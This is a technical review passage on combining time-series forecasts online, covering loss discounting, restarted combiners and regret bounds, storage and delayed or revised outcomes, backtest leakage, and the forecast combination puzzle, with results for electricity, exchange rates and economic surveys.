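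The framework's score also depends less on the choice of setting. In the simulation, dynamic model averaging scored −0.70 with γ = 0.95 and −0.49 with γ = 0.6. The two-layer version scored −0.42 or −0.43 throughout the same range of γ′. When Bernaciak and Griffin chose γ′ using only the first ten years of exchange-rate data, the smaller pool scored 22.15, almost the same as the best score in hindsight. Each added layer makes the final discount factor matter less, and the limit of adding layers scored −0.41 in the simulation.

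A tiny floor on the weights also made a large difference in the simulation. Dynamic model averaging with γ = 1 should match Bayesian model averaging, but it scored −0.80, while Bayesian model averaging scored −4.34. The only difference between the two rules is that dynamic model averaging adds 10⁻²⁰ to every weight before rescaling, so that no weight can reach zero. Like fixed share, this lets a model regain weight after a long run of bad forecasts.

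The framework did not help when Bernaciak and Griffin combined four models of US inflation over 100 quarters. The framework and dynamic model averaging both scored between −0.02 and −0.04, while the best single model scored −0.02. An equal average of the two models with the best recent scores scored −0.01. In some periods all four models missed in the same direction, so no weighted average could come close to the outcome. A method that did not require weights to be non-negative and sum to one scored 0.06. Its mean forecast was higher than all four models' forecasts on six dates.

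### Different memories inside the forecasters

Combinations that differ only in how they discount losses tend to make similar errors. Varying how much history the forecasters themselves use can help more. In *Encoding Time Series Dynamics with Sliding-Window Signatures for Online Forecasting*, Drobac, Brégère and colleagues (2026) predict French electricity demand two days ahead with six versions of one model. Each version summarises the last 2, 7, 14, 28, 84 or 168 days of demand and temperature. Bernstein Online Aggregation, the relative of exponential weighting described earlier, combines their forecasts separately for each half-hour of the day.

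From January 2024 to June 2026, the combination's root mean squared error was 1,168 MW. This was 7% lower than the 1,257 MW error from using the best single window for each half-hour, chosen in hindsight. In a second test, Drobac and colleagues replaced the detailed summaries with a few raw temperature and demand values. Combining six of these simpler models reduced the error by only 1%, from 1,625 to 1,607 MW. The simpler models' errors had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.61 for the original six.

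This method sets the weights using a rule with full memory, so it varies how much history each forecast uses, but not how quickly the combiner discounts past losses.

### Starting new copies of the combiner

A simple way to discard old losses is to reset the weights to equal values at regular intervals. The OneNet paper analyses this rule and shows that the best interval for limiting regret on stretches of $L$ updates is about $L^{2/3}$ updates, in which case the regret also grows like $L^{2/3}$. For stretches of 80 updates, the best interval is about 19 updates. The user has to choose $L$ in advance, and each reset discards evidence that may still be useful.

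In 2009, Hazan and Seshadhri proposed a method that starts a new copy of the learning algorithm at every update and keeps the older copies running. Here, the algorithm is exponential weighting over the $K$ forecasters. A second set of weights combines the copies. In the reversal example, a copy that starts when B overtakes A uses only the losses since then. With η = 0.5 and a gap of 0.1, it gives B 73% of the weight after 20 updates, while the slow weights still give A 95%.

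The copies have records of different lengths, so the combiner can't simply compare their total losses. One solution is to pretend that, before it started, each copy had the same loss as the combined forecast. If $\ell_{i,s}$ is the loss at update $i$ of the copy that started at update $s$, and $\hat\ell_i$ is the loss of the combined forecast, the weight of that copy after update $\tau$ is

$$u_{\tau,s}\;\propto\;\exp\left(-\eta\sum_{i=s}^{\tau}\left(\ell_{i,s}-\hat\ell_i\right)\right).$$

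A new copy enters with an exponent of zero. An older copy has more weight than a new one only if it has beaten the combined forecast since it started.

For squared error, the earlier proof extends easily. Let forecasts and outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and set η = ½. Over any stretch of updates, consider the copy that started at the beginning of the stretch. The combined forecast's total loss is at most $\ln T/\eta$ above that copy's, because there are $T$ copies by the end of the record. The copy's total loss is in turn at most $\ln K/\eta$ above that of any single forecaster. The regret on every stretch is therefore at most

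$$\frac{\ln T+\ln K}{\eta}.$$

With two forecasters and 160 updates, this is 11.5 for any stretch, whatever its length. That is still a lot for a short stretch, and an equal average has a better guarantee for stretches of fewer than 24 updates.

A record with one switch consists of two stretches, so the switching regret is at most 23. Fixed share has a bound of 14.9 in the same case, but only if its share α suits a record with exactly one switch. The bound of 23 is larger because it doesn't require knowing how often the best forecaster changes.

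For losses that are convex but lack the special property of squared error, the guarantee takes a different form. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) distinguishes two versions of regret. Adaptive regret is the largest regret on any stretch, whatever its length. In the worst case it grows at least like $\sqrt T$, so with 10,000 updates it gives no useful limit for stretches of around 100 or fewer. Strongly adaptive regret has a separate limit for each length. An algorithm is strongly adaptive if, on every stretch of length $\tau$, its regret is at most the best possible bound for that length times a factor that grows like a power of $\ln T$. For exponential weighting, the best bound is proportional to $\sqrt{\tau\ln K}$.

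Daniely, Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz showed in *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2015) that such algorithms exist for many learning problems. Their method can turn any algorithm with low ordinary regret into one with low regret on every stretch, and its switching regret is also close to the best possible. *Improved Strongly Adaptive Online Learning using Coin Betting* (2016) reduces the logarithmic factor. Its method shares the weight among the currently running copies that have done better than the combined forecast.

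The main drawback of starting a new copy at every update is the computation, since after 160 updates there are 160 copies, each with its own weights. A schedule of doubling lengths needs far fewer copies. One restarts at every update, another at every second update, another at every fourth and so on. After 160 updates only eight copies are running, and the number grows by one each time the record doubles in length. Any stretch of updates can still be divided into blocks that each run from one restart of a copy to its next. Updates 81 to 160, for example, split into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 32, 32 and 1. The regret bounds for the blocks add up, which makes the guarantee somewhat weaker.

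### How often the best memory length changes

TempRA's fixed coefficients assume that the best blend of memory lengths does not change after the validation period. The ELF-Weighter and the Loss Discounting Framework with γ′ = 1 don't require the best memory length to be known at the start, but their guarantees compare them with the best fixed memory length. With γ′ = 0.8, the value that worked best for the larger pool of exchange-rate models, the framework bases its choice on roughly the last five months. This makes sense only if the best memory length changes occasionally but usually stays the same for several months.

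OneNet's correction can change at every step because it depends on the previous step's forecasts and outcome. The small network that computes it can learn a lasting rule only if the same pattern of recent errors keeps requiring the same correction. The algorithms that start new copies don't assume anything about how often conditions change, but their guarantees are weak over short stretches.

The exchange-rate study gives some evidence that the best memory length varies over time. In one test, Bernaciak and Griffin selected a single model each month to manage a currency portfolio. With γ′ = 1, the discount factor for the models settled at 0.9 and stayed there. With γ′ = 0.7, it fell during periods of high volatility, such as the 2008 financial crisis and the Brexit referendum, and the portfolio earned higher risk-adjusted returns. The test of TempRA's three views is weaker evidence because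 it found that the best view differed between datasets, which a fixed blend chosen separately for each dataset can handle.

The time between updates also matters. If a combiner updates every 200 hours, as the ELF-Weighter does on hourly data, γ′ = 0.8 corresponds to about six weeks of results. At that interval, in the example with two forecasters and 160 updates, the guarantee for new copies becomes useful only for stretches of more than six months.

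## What must be stored, and when a loss becomes known

A combiner's weights take up almost no storage, even when it keeps several sets of them. Forecasts take up far more, because the combiner has to hold each one until its outcome arrives. With a long horizon the wait can last weeks, so the loss reflects how well the forecasters did some time ago.

### Using the whole history without storing it

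A slow weight depends on every past loss, but exponential weighting needs only the sum of each forecaster's losses. The combiner can add the latest loss to that sum and then discard the loss itself. Discounting and fixed share also need only one number per forecaster.

A window requires storing individual losses, because the oldest one has to be subtracted when it drops out. The ELF-Weighter's fast weight uses six losses per forecaster, the newest and five from storage. Lee and colleagues point out that these recent losses are the only ones the method has to store.

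| Rule | Numbers kept between updates | Two forecasters, after 160 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Slow weight, discounting or fixed share | 1 per forecaster | 2 |
| Window of six losses | 5 per forecaster | 10 |
| New copies on a doubling schedule | 1 per forecaster plus 1, for each copy | 24 |
| New copy at every update | 1 per forecaster plus 1, for each copy | 480 |

On the doubling schedule, going from 160 to 320 updates adds one copy, which consists of three numbers. The ELF-Weighter must store 13 numbers per series: ten losses and the fast, slow and merge weights.

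Nobody can recover the individual losses from a running total, and anyone who later wants a window of 12 losses or a different discount factor will need them. Storing them takes little space when updates are rare. With an update every 200 hours, two forecasters produce only 168 losses in nearly two years, so saving space is a poor reason to prefer discounting to a window.

### Why programs keep logarithms

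The recursive formula for the slow weight stores A's weight $w$ and computes B's as $1-w$. A standard 64-bit number has about 16 significant digits, so once the log-odds reach about 37, $w$ can round to exactly 1, which makes B's weight exactly 0. B can then never regain any weight, because each later update only multiplies its weight by some factor.

In the reversal example, with a loss gap of 1.0 and η = 0.5, the log-odds reach 40 after 80 updates. A program that followed the formula literally might then never return to B, however badly A did afterwards. With 32-bit numbers, the limit is a log-odds of about 17, which A would reach after 34 updates.

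Storing the log-odds or the summed losses avoids the problem, since a value like 40 is easy to store. Computing weights directly from the summed losses can still fail. If both forecasters lose 1.5 per update and η = 0.5, both exponentials $e^{-\eta L}$ round to zero in 64-bit arithmetic after about 1,000 updates, and the weights become zero divided by zero. Subtracting the smallest summed loss from all of them first avoids this, because it makes the largest exponential equal to 1 and leaves the weights unchanged. Storing the sums also lets the user change η later without going back to the individual losses.

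### The loss of a blended forecast

The merge step compares the fast-weighted forecast with the slow-weighted one, so it requires the loss of each. Under absolute error, these losses cannot be calculated from the losses of A and B alone. Suppose the temperature turns out to be 22, and A and B each have an absolute error of 2. If A forecast 20 and B forecast 24, their equal average is exactly right. If both forecast 20, their average also has an error of 2.

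A company that logs only the MASE of each of its models could therefore add slow and fast weights years later, but not the merge weight, which requires the forecasts themselves. At each update, the ELF-Weighter takes 200 forecasts from each of the two forecasters. With a horizon of 336, that makes 2 × 200 × 336 = 134,400 numbers per series, about 10,000 times as many as the weights and losses. For the traffic dataset, which has 862 series, that is about 116 million numbers, or roughly 460 megabytes at four bytes each, which is manageable on a server but not on a small device.

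To refit the linear forecaster, the system also stores a 520 × 520 matrix and a 520 × 336 matrix. Together they hold about 445,000 numbers before the system drops the highest frequencies.

Under squared error, three sums can replace the scored forecasts: the sums of A's squared errors, B's squared errors and the products of their errors. These sums are the moments in TempRA's recent view, and they are enough to calculate the squared error of a blend with any weight, even one chosen afterwards. In the temperature example, the product of the errors is −4 if B forecast 24 and +4 if B forecast 20. The squared error of the equal average is ¼ × 4 + ¼ × 4 + ½ × (−4) = 0 in the first case and 4 in the second.

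With $K$ forecasters, $K(K+1)/2$ sums are enough, so three forecasters need six. In *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*, Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026) stored these sums for each test and used them afterwards to calculate how the equal average and other fixed weights would have performed.

The log score requires storing even less. When a combination is a weighted average of the forecasters' densities, its density at the outcome is the same weighted average of their densities there, so the individual scores for an outcome determine the combined score. The second layer of the Loss Discounting Framework can therefore work from the models' scores alone.

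### Waiting for the outcome

For any loss function, the combiner must store each forecast until it can be scored. An outcome matures once the whole horizon $H$ has passed, so at time $t$ the combiner can fully score only forecasts made at time $t-H$ or earlier.

A forecaster that issues a 336-hour forecast every hour always has 336 forecasts that have not matured. Storing these for two forecasters takes 225,792 numbers. A program can halve this by scoring each hour of a forecast when its outcome arrives and then discarding that hour, as long as it has already fixed the weights of the blends it will score.

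Kim and colleagues follow this rule, as do Zhang and colleagues in ECHO. Both teams also score each forecast as originally issued. Recomputing old forecasts with an updated model would save storage, but the model might already have learned from the outcomes used to score it, so its loss would look too low.

The ELF-Weighter's pseudocode assumes that the outcomes of all 200 forecasts are known. It does not specify whether these are the latest 200 issued or the latest 200 that have matured, and only the matured forecasts' outcomes are available in live use. At a horizon of 336 hours, the matured forecasts are between 336 and 535 hours old at the update, and the combiner then uses their losses for another 200 hours.

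This delay of 336 hours equals about 1.7 updates. In the reversal example, the slow weight would need nearly 82 updates to return to one half instead of 80, which hardly matters, but the fast weight would need nearly five instead of three. Long horizons therefore remove much of the speed that justifies having a fast weight. At a horizon of 30 hours, the delay is only 0.15 updates, which is negligible.

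Zhang and colleagues reran ELF, the full system with its linear forecaster, at a horizon of 64 steps under the stricter rule of using only matured outcomes. The combination of ELF and the foundation model TimesFM 2.5 had a squared error 1% to 4% lower than TimesFM 2.5 alone on three groups of datasets, but 14% higher on exchange rates.

### What delay does to regret

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) showed that delay multiplies the regret in adversarial problems, where the losses can follow any sequence, but only adds to it in stochastic problems, where the losses are random draws from a fixed distribution.

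A simple construction shows where the multiplication comes from. Suppose each loss arrives $d$ updates late. Run $d+1$ copies of exponential weighting in rotation, so that each copy sets the weights at every $(d+1)$-th update. When a copy's turn comes round again, the loss from its previous turn has arrived, so the ordinary bound applies to its $T/(d+1)$ updates. Adding up the bounds of all the copies gives

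$$(d+1)\,M\sqrt{\frac{T\ln K}{2(d+1)}}=M\sqrt{\frac{(d+1)\,T\ln K}{2}} .$$

With a delay of $d$ updates, the bound is $\sqrt{d+1}$ times as large as without delay. Kim and colleagues note that the ordinary update, without rotation, also has a bound of this form. For two forecasters, 84 updates and losses of up to 3, a delay of two updates raises the bound from 16.2 to 28.0, or from 0.19 to 0.33 per update.

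Updating more often doesn't remove the effect of the delay on the worst-case bound. The hourly transformer data cover 17,420 hours, so a combiner that updated every hour at a horizon of 336 would make 17,420 updates. Its bound per update would still be about 0.25, the same as for 52 updates without delay, because the bound depends on how many times the horizon fits into the record.

Delay does much less harm in the stochastic case because the combiner gets the same evidence, only later. If A is better by 0.1 on average, keeping equal weights for two extra updates at the start adds about 0.1 to the total loss, however long the record is. Real series fall between the two cases. A long calm stretch resembles the stochastic case, but for a while after each change of conditions the combiner acts on outdated losses.

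### Tests that use outcomes too early

In a test on past data, all the outcomes are available from the start, so it is easy to give a method information it would not have had in practice. Lau, Shao and Yeung (2025), in *Fast and Slow Streams for Online Time Series Forecasting without Information Leakage*, found this problem in the standard test for neural networks that keep training as data arrive, which also produced the OneNet results.

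Their example has a horizon of four steps. At time 11, the network trains on the outcomes for times 8 to 11. Its next forecast covers times 9 to 12, and the test scores all four values, although the network has just trained on three of them. At a horizon of 48, it would have trained on 47 of the 48 values, with only one still in the future.

Lau and colleagues changed the test so that every forecast covers only future steps and the network trains on a forecast only after its last outcome has arrived. They did not score the same network with and without the leak, so they did not measure the size of its effect. Their results show that online training can increase error when outcomes are delayed. They tested DLinear, a simple linear model, on one set of hourly transformer readings. At a horizon of one step, training after every outcome reduced its squared error from 0.47 to 0.39. At 48 steps,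 the same procedure with delayed outcomes raised the error from 3.39 to 6.25.

Their own method trains the network with two streams. The slow stream uses recent examples with complete outcomes. The fast stream uses the newest outcome at once and fills in the missing ones with the network's own forecasts. With DLinear as the main network on the electricity-consumption data at a horizon of 48, the squared error was 26.8 without online training, 30.7 with the fast stream alone, 6.4 with the slow stream alone and 6.2 with both. Waiting for complete outcomes therefore reduced the error substantially, while training on incomplete ones helped only when added to the slow stream.

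A combination weight is a single number and cannot memorise outcomes the way a network can, so a leak probably inflates its results less. But the leak would still shift weight towards whichever forecaster was more accurate in the hours about to be scored.

Kim and colleagues measured how much early outcomes improved PETSA, a method that adjusts the inputs and outputs of a forecasting model during use. PETSA reduced DLinear's squared error on exchange rates by 19.9% with partly observed horizons, but by only 3.3% with matured outcomes alone. They stress that using the part of a horizon that has already passed is legitimate, so the difference does not measure leakage alone. Still, two methods are hard to compare unless both follow the same rule about which outcomes they can use.

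### A combiner that uses only matured losses

Kim and colleagues wanted to improve a forecasting model that can't be retrained, without ever making it much worse. They combine three forecasters: the original model, the model with a static correction and the model with an online correction. A small network, fitted once on training data, supplies the static correction. The online correction comes from linear maps, which take another training step each time the outcomes of 64 more forecasts become known.

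The weights follow the plain exponential rule with full memory and η = 0.1, so the method uses slow weights but no fast weights or merge step. The loss is the squared error divided by the original model's mean squared error on held-out data from before the test, which puts all datasets on the same scale. Varying η over a sixfold range changed the error by at most 1.14%.

Delay is a particular problem at the start, because no loss is known until one full horizon has passed. One test used exchange rates, a horizon of 96 and only two forecasters, the original model PatchTST and its online correction. Used alone, the online correction raised the squared error on this series by 65%. The combiner gave it half the weight for the first 96 forecasts. Its weight fell to zero between forecasts 144 and 156, but the combiner's error over the whole test was still 5.8% higher than PatchTST's.

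The remedy is a warm start, in which the combiner runs the same updates on $H+200$ held-out forecasts (296 at this horizon) before the test and begins the test with the resulting weights. In the exchange-rate example, the combiner with a warm start gave the harmful correction almost no weight from the beginning and matched PatchTST.

The main test covered seven datasets and four original models at a horizon of 96. Kim's team trained DLinear and PatchTST on each dataset and used the foundation models Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM as they were. The table shows changes in squared error relative to the original model across the 28 dataset-model pairs.

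| Method | Mean change | Pairs improved | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average of the three forecasters | −1.54% | 24 | +9.06% |
| Static correction alone | −2.24% | 28 | −0.09% |
| Combination without the static correction | −2.43% | 21 | +0.47% |
| Combination of all three | −3.99% | 25 | +0.15% |

The largest improvement was 11.5%, for Chronos-Bolt on transformer readings taken every 15 minutes. The worst deterioration measured was 0.15%, though the regret bound would allow much more.

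The equal average did badly on exchange rates because it gave a third of the weight to the harmful online correction. The static correction alone improved every pair, and a rank test showed no significant difference between it and the combination. Someone who cared only about the worst case on these datasets would have had no reason to combine forecasts. The combination gained more on average because it could shift weight to the online correction on the 15-minute transformer data, where the static correction gained less than 1%.

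More elaborate weighting rules did not help. On the same forecasts, fixed share came within 0.05 percentage points of the plain rule with a very small α, but was 1.41 points worse with α = 0.01. Bernstein Online Aggregation came within 0.15 points of the plain rule. The best fixed weights in hindsight beat the combination by a median of 0.8 points, so a better choice of fixed weights could have gained little.

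### Provisional and settled outcomes

An outcome can be revised even after it has matured. In Europe, national grid operators publish a forecast of the next day's electricity load. A provisional figure for the actual load appears within an hour of the period it covers, and a settled figure follows up to three months later. Kim and colleagues applied their combiner to these forecasts in seven zones, each with a single electricity price. The table gives the change in squared error relative to the grid operator's own forecast.

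| Zone | Average revision | Learn from provisional, score on provisional | Learn from provisional, score on settled | Learn from settled after 30 days, score on settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 0.6% | −57.3% | −53.2% | −46.9% |
| Portugal | 2.2% | −2.4% | −0.1% | −9.2% |
| Croatia | 2.6% | −0.3% | −0.6% | −15.7% |
| Belgium | 3.2% | −0.1% | +0.2% | −6.5% |
| Denmark | 3.9% | −0.5% | +0.4% | −11.2% |
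| Germany | 5.9% | −25.0% | −25.0% | −43.7% |
| Italy | 9.4% | −10.1% | +6.2% | −50.2% |

When scored on the provisional figures, the combination lowered the error in all seven zones. The online correction alone would have raised the error by 85% in Denmark, where the original forecast was the most accurate of the seven. The static correction raised the error slightly in three zones, though it had not done so on any benchmark.

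Scored on the settled figures, the same forecasts improved only four zones, and Italy went from a clear gain to a loss. Reweighting can't repair this. Suppose the settled outcome is higher than the provisional one by $b$, and let $e_k$ be the provisional outcome minus forecaster $k$'s forecast. Every forecaster's error then rises by $b$, and because the weights sum to one, so does the combined error:

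$$\sum_k w_k(e_k+b)=\sum_k w_k e_k+b .$$

The combination again improved the forecasts for all seven zones when it learned from the settled figures, even though these arrived 30 days late. Compared with receiving them at once, the delay worsened the results by at most 2.9 percentage points in four zones and by between 6 and 18 points in Hungary, Germany and Italy. Learning from the right outcome a month late was therefore better than learning from the wrong one immediately, except in Hungary, because its figures hardly changed.

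Part of the gain has little to do with combining forecasts. In Italy, multiplying the grid company's forecast by a fixed ratio of settled to provisional load for each hour of the day reduced the error by 82%, far more than the combination did. The same adjustment raised the error by 33% in Hungary and 66% in Denmark. The combination was safer across zones, but the fixed ratio did better where the revision from provisional to settled load was stable.

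Learning from settled figures requires little storage here. With one 24-hour forecast per day from each of three forecasters, a 30-day delay means keeping about 2,200 numbers per zone. A combiner could also use provisional losses at first and replace them in the running totals later, if it kept both those losses and the forecasts. The weights would then reflect the settled figures, but the corrections would still have been learned from the provisional ones.

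The 30-day delay also hurt Bernstein Online Aggregation, which performed worse than the plain exponential rule. Kim and colleagues attribute this to its self-tuned learning rates, which concentrated on recent evidence that was already out of date. A fast weight could be vulnerable for the same reason, although they did not test one.

### Three conditions for use

Kim and colleagues' failed experiments led them to three conditions for using the combiner. One is that the forecasters must change little between making a forecast and its loss becoming known. When they added a fourth forecaster, based on PETSA, that kept training quickly, the worst result for DLinear went from a 0.30% improvement to a 1.22% deterioration. On one dataset, the combination was worse than all four of its members. The weights reflected how the fourth forecaster had done one horizon earlier, but it had since become a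 different model. Slowing its training tenfold removed the harm, though they chose that speed after seeing the test results.

The ELF-Weighter's linear forecaster raises a similar concern in its first months, when each refit can change it a lot. At a horizon of 336 hours, the system refits the forecaster once or twice between issuing a forecast and scoring it, so even the newest losses come from an earlier version of the forecaster.

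The combination also needs enough data, both before the test and during it. For DLinear on exchange rates at a horizon of 192, the warm start left only 120 held-out forecasts for fitting the online correction. The warm start gave that correction more than 96% of the weight in four of five runs, and the combination ended 23% worse than DLinear. At a horizon of 96, with 303 forecasts left for fitting, the same pair improved. A weekly influenza series with 966 observations was too short in every configuration tested. On the load data, a 90-day delay was impossible because the warm start alone would have used 291 of the 297 held-out days.

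Finally, the combiner must learn from the same version of the outcome that its users will judge it by, as the Italian results illustrate.

Meeting all three conditions does not rule out harm. On the load data, Kim's team added a fourth forecaster that corrects the original forecast by its average recent error. It changed slowly, and there was enough data to fit the others. The average improvement across the seven zones rose from 13.7% to 20.9%, but Denmark's error rose by 5.0%. The new forecaster had done well during the warm start and began the test with 60% of the weight. The combiner later reduced this weight to almost nothing, but most of the extra error came from forecasts the combiner issued before the first losses became known.

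## Static ensembles, and results in electricity, weather, economics and epidemics

An adaptive combiner is only worth running if it beats the equal average, which needs no past losses and can't be misled by noise in them. In 2004 Stock and Watson compared many weighting schemes for economic forecasts and found that the best often adapted little or not at all to the data, as *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) recounts. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle, because optimal weights exist in theory, but weights estimated from past errors often forecast worse than equal weights.

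### What it costs to estimate a weight

Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, explain the puzzle with a calculation that needs only two forecasters. Suppose A and B are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero, with error variances $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ and correlation $\rho$. The optimal weight on A, which Bates and Granger derived in 1969, has the same form as the weight in TempRA's recent view, with the true variances and correlation in place of recent averages:

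$$w^*=\frac{\sigma_B^2-\rho\sigma_A\sigma_B}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\sigma_A\sigma_B}$$

The denominator is the variance of $f_A-f_B$, the difference between the two forecasts. Any other weight raises the error variance by $(w-w^*)^2\,\mathrm{var}(f_A-f_B)$.

In practice the weight is an estimate, $\hat w$, which depends on the errors that happened to fall in the record. If $\hat w$ is right on average and independent of the forecasts it is about to combine, the error variance exceeds the optimum by

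$$\mathrm{var}(\hat w)\cdot\mathrm{var}(f_A-f_B).$$

The equal average has no such penalty, but its weight differs from the optimal weight $w^*$ by a fixed amount, which adds $(w^*-\tfrac12)^2\,\mathrm{var}(f_A-f_B)$ to the expected squared error. Both penalties are proportional to $\mathrm{var}(f_A-f_B)$, so an estimated weight beats the equal average only if its standard deviation is smaller than the distance between $w^*$ and one half.

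If forecasts A and B have error variances of 1.0 and 1.2, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the optimal weight on A is 0.72, which gives a combined error variance of 0.966. Equal weights give 0.988, which is 2.3% higher. The optimal weight's advantage over equal weights disappears when the weight has to be estimated and the estimate has a standard deviation above about 0.22.

Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, analyse the most favourable case, in which the error variances and correlations never change. Estimating weights for $m$ forecasters by least squares from $T$ past forecasts then raises the expected squared error by a fraction $(m-1)/T$ of its optimal value. In the example this increase is $0.966/T$, which falls to the 0.022 at stake when $T$ is 43, so the record needed is almost 11 years of quarterly data. With ten forecasters instead of two, the fraction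 would be nine times as large.

It takes far longer to demonstrate the advantage than to obtain it. If the errors are normal and independent over time, someone who knew the optimal weight from the start would need about 700 scored forecasts before its average advantage over equal weights reached two standard errors. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) makes a related point about statistical tests in general, that two combinations of the same forecasters differ meaningfully only if their weights are surprisingly far apart, and that uncertainty in the underlying models can easily hide the effect of different weights.

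A simpler formula can work better than the optimal one because it requires fewer estimates. Leaving out the correlation gives A a weight of $\sigma_B^2/(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2)$, which is 0.55 in the example, and the combined forecast has an error variance of 0.980. That is only about a third of the possible gain, but the weight fluctuates much less. Claeskens and colleagues compared the two formulas by simulating a series in which each value depends on the previous two. One forecaster used the latest value and the other used the value before it. The combiner estimated its weight from 30 observations, and they repeated the experiment a million times for each setting.

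| Larger error variance ÷ smaller | Equal weights | Estimated, ignoring correlation | Estimated, full formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.032 | 1.034 | 1.067 |
| 1.12 | 1.312 | 1.310 | 1.349 |
| 2.27 | 2.706 | 2.320 | 2.284 |

The table gives error variances. When the forecasters were similar, the full formula did about 3% worse than equal weights. When one had more than twice the error variance of the other, the full formula did 16% better, and the cruder formula was nearly as good.

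The calculation above assumed that the weight was independent of the forecasts. If it isn't, the combination can be biased even though both forecasters are unbiased, because the weight may tend to be high when A's forecast is high.

Changing conditions make estimation harder. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) cites work by Hendry and Clements showing that when all the models are wrong and the data undergo breaks, methods that aim for the optimal weights may do worse than the equal average. Elliott and Liao point out that, under such changes, a regression on the whole record estimates the average of the past optimal weights, which may not suit the present. Using only recent data addresses this but increases the estimation error, and the choice between slow and fast weights involves the same trade-off.

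### When adaptive weights should win

The same formulas show how much forecasters must differ for estimated weights to beat equal ones. In every row of the next table, forecaster A's error variance is 1.0. The last column gives the number of past forecasts needed for estimated optimal weights to match the accuracy of equal weights.

| Error variance of B | Correlation | Optimal weight on A | Error variance, optimal | Error variance, equal | Past forecasts needed |
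|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.815 | 0.824 | 90 |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.966 | 0.988 | 43 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.882 | 0.931 | 18 |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.946 | 1.104 | 6 |

If B's error variance is twice A's, the combiner needs only a few forecasts. If it is only 20% higher, the combiner needs dozens, and the improvement is 1% or 2%.

Plain exponential weighting has a further problem, described earlier. It eventually puts all the weight on A, which gives an error variance of 1.0, worse than the equal average in the first three rows. Putting all the weight on A beats equal weights only if the optimal weight on A is above ¾, because only then is the optimum closer to 1 than to ½. The gradient version avoids this problem.

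A fast weight has the same problem. In the second row, a window of six squared errors with η = 0.5 gives A about 60% of the weight on average, which is sensible, but the weight's standard deviation is about 0.28. Assuming normal errors that are independent over time, the combined forecast has an error variance of about 1.01, so the fast weight is slightly worse than the equal average and about as good as A alone.

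If A and B swap their error variances halfway through the record, the best fixed weight is one half, so even fixed weights fitted in hindsight do no better than the equal average. Only a combiner that changes its weights can do better, but it has to relearn them after the swap. It would need about 43 new forecasts to match equal weights with the error variances in the second row, and about six with those in the last row. So adaptive weights should beat equal weights when differences in skill are large and last long enough for the combiner to score many forecasts.

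With more forecasters, a large gain over averaging can also come from dropping some of them. Elliott and Liao looked for the cases where averaging loses the most, assuming equal error variances, no negative correlations and no negative optimal weights. They separate each forecaster's own error from the part of the outcome that nobody could predict. In the worst cases for averaging, the best strategy is to drop some forecasters and average the rest equally. With three forecasters, this happens when A's and B's own errors are uncorrelated and C's have a correlation of ½ with each of them. Averaging all three gives a variance of 5/9, while dropping C gives ½. The first is 11% larger, and the percentage shrinks once we add the unpredictable part to both. A weighting rule that does little more than identify the forecasters to drop can therefore achieve much of the possible gain.

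### Surveys of professional forecasters

Economic surveys are a hard test for adaptive weights because they produce few outcomes and their participants read the same news. Elliott and Liao studied predictions of real gross domestic product up to 2019 from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has collected quarterly forecasts since 1968. For every pair of forecasters with at least 40 quarters in common, they estimated the correlation between the forecasters' own errors, leaving out shocks that nobody could have predicted. All the correlations were positive and most were high, and the two forecasters in a pair tended to have similar error variances.

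They then formed all 6,648 groups of three forecasters who shared more than 40 quarters, and compared the equal average with weights fitted by least squares. On the data used for fitting, the fitted weights always did better, as they must. On new data, the equal average did better in about half the groups. The groups share many forecasters and quarters, so they provide much less evidence than 6,648 separate tests would. But the result is what the calculation predicts when the gains are small and the record is only slightly longer than the break-even point.

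Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013) asked the same question about the European Central Bank's survey in *Combining expert forecasts: Can anything beat the simple average?* They compared the equal average, a static combination, with trimmed averages, weights based on past performance, least-squares weights and several other methods. Few methods beat the equal average for economic growth and unemployment. They found stronger evidence of improvement for inflation, but after allowing for the number of methods they had tried, they cautioned against assuming that it would last.

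A more recent method adds information that past losses do not contain. Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, choose the weights at each forecast to minimise

$$g\!\left(\sum_k w_k^2\,(f_k-\bar f)^2\right)+\lambda\,\Phi(w),$$

where $\bar f$ is the centre of the current forecasts and $g$ is an increasing function such as the logarithm. The first term reduces the weight of forecasters who are far from the others today. The second is a penalty for moving away from a set of prior weights, which can come from past performance, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. A forecaster with a good record can thus keep some influence when they disagree with the crowd.

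Unlike a loss-based weight, the first term needs no outcome, so it can respond to an unusual forecast before anyone knows whether it was wrong. But the outlier may be the only forecaster who is right. Su and colleagues report that the method beat benchmarks based only on current forecasts and those based only on past performance, both on the US survey and on forecasts of Walmart's product sales. It did consistently well when the two terms had similar influence. Their theory supports a weaker claim, that as the number of forecasters grows, the method's error approaches the same limit as that of the equal average, at the same rate.

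### A thousand neural networks and US growth

The clearest success for adaptive weights in economics comes from *From Many Models, One*, the study of randomly generated neural networks described earlier. It tested 16 pools of 1,000 networks over the 48 quarters from 2008 to 2019. The pools covered four network designs, each with four ways of varying the networks. The table shows squared errors relative to a constant forecast, averaged over the four designs. The second method weights each network by the inverse of its mean squared error over the last four quarters.

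| What differs between networks | Equal average | Inverse error, four quarters | Follow the leader | AdaHedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random parameters only | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Also how quickly old inputs fade | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Also the training penalty | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| All three | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

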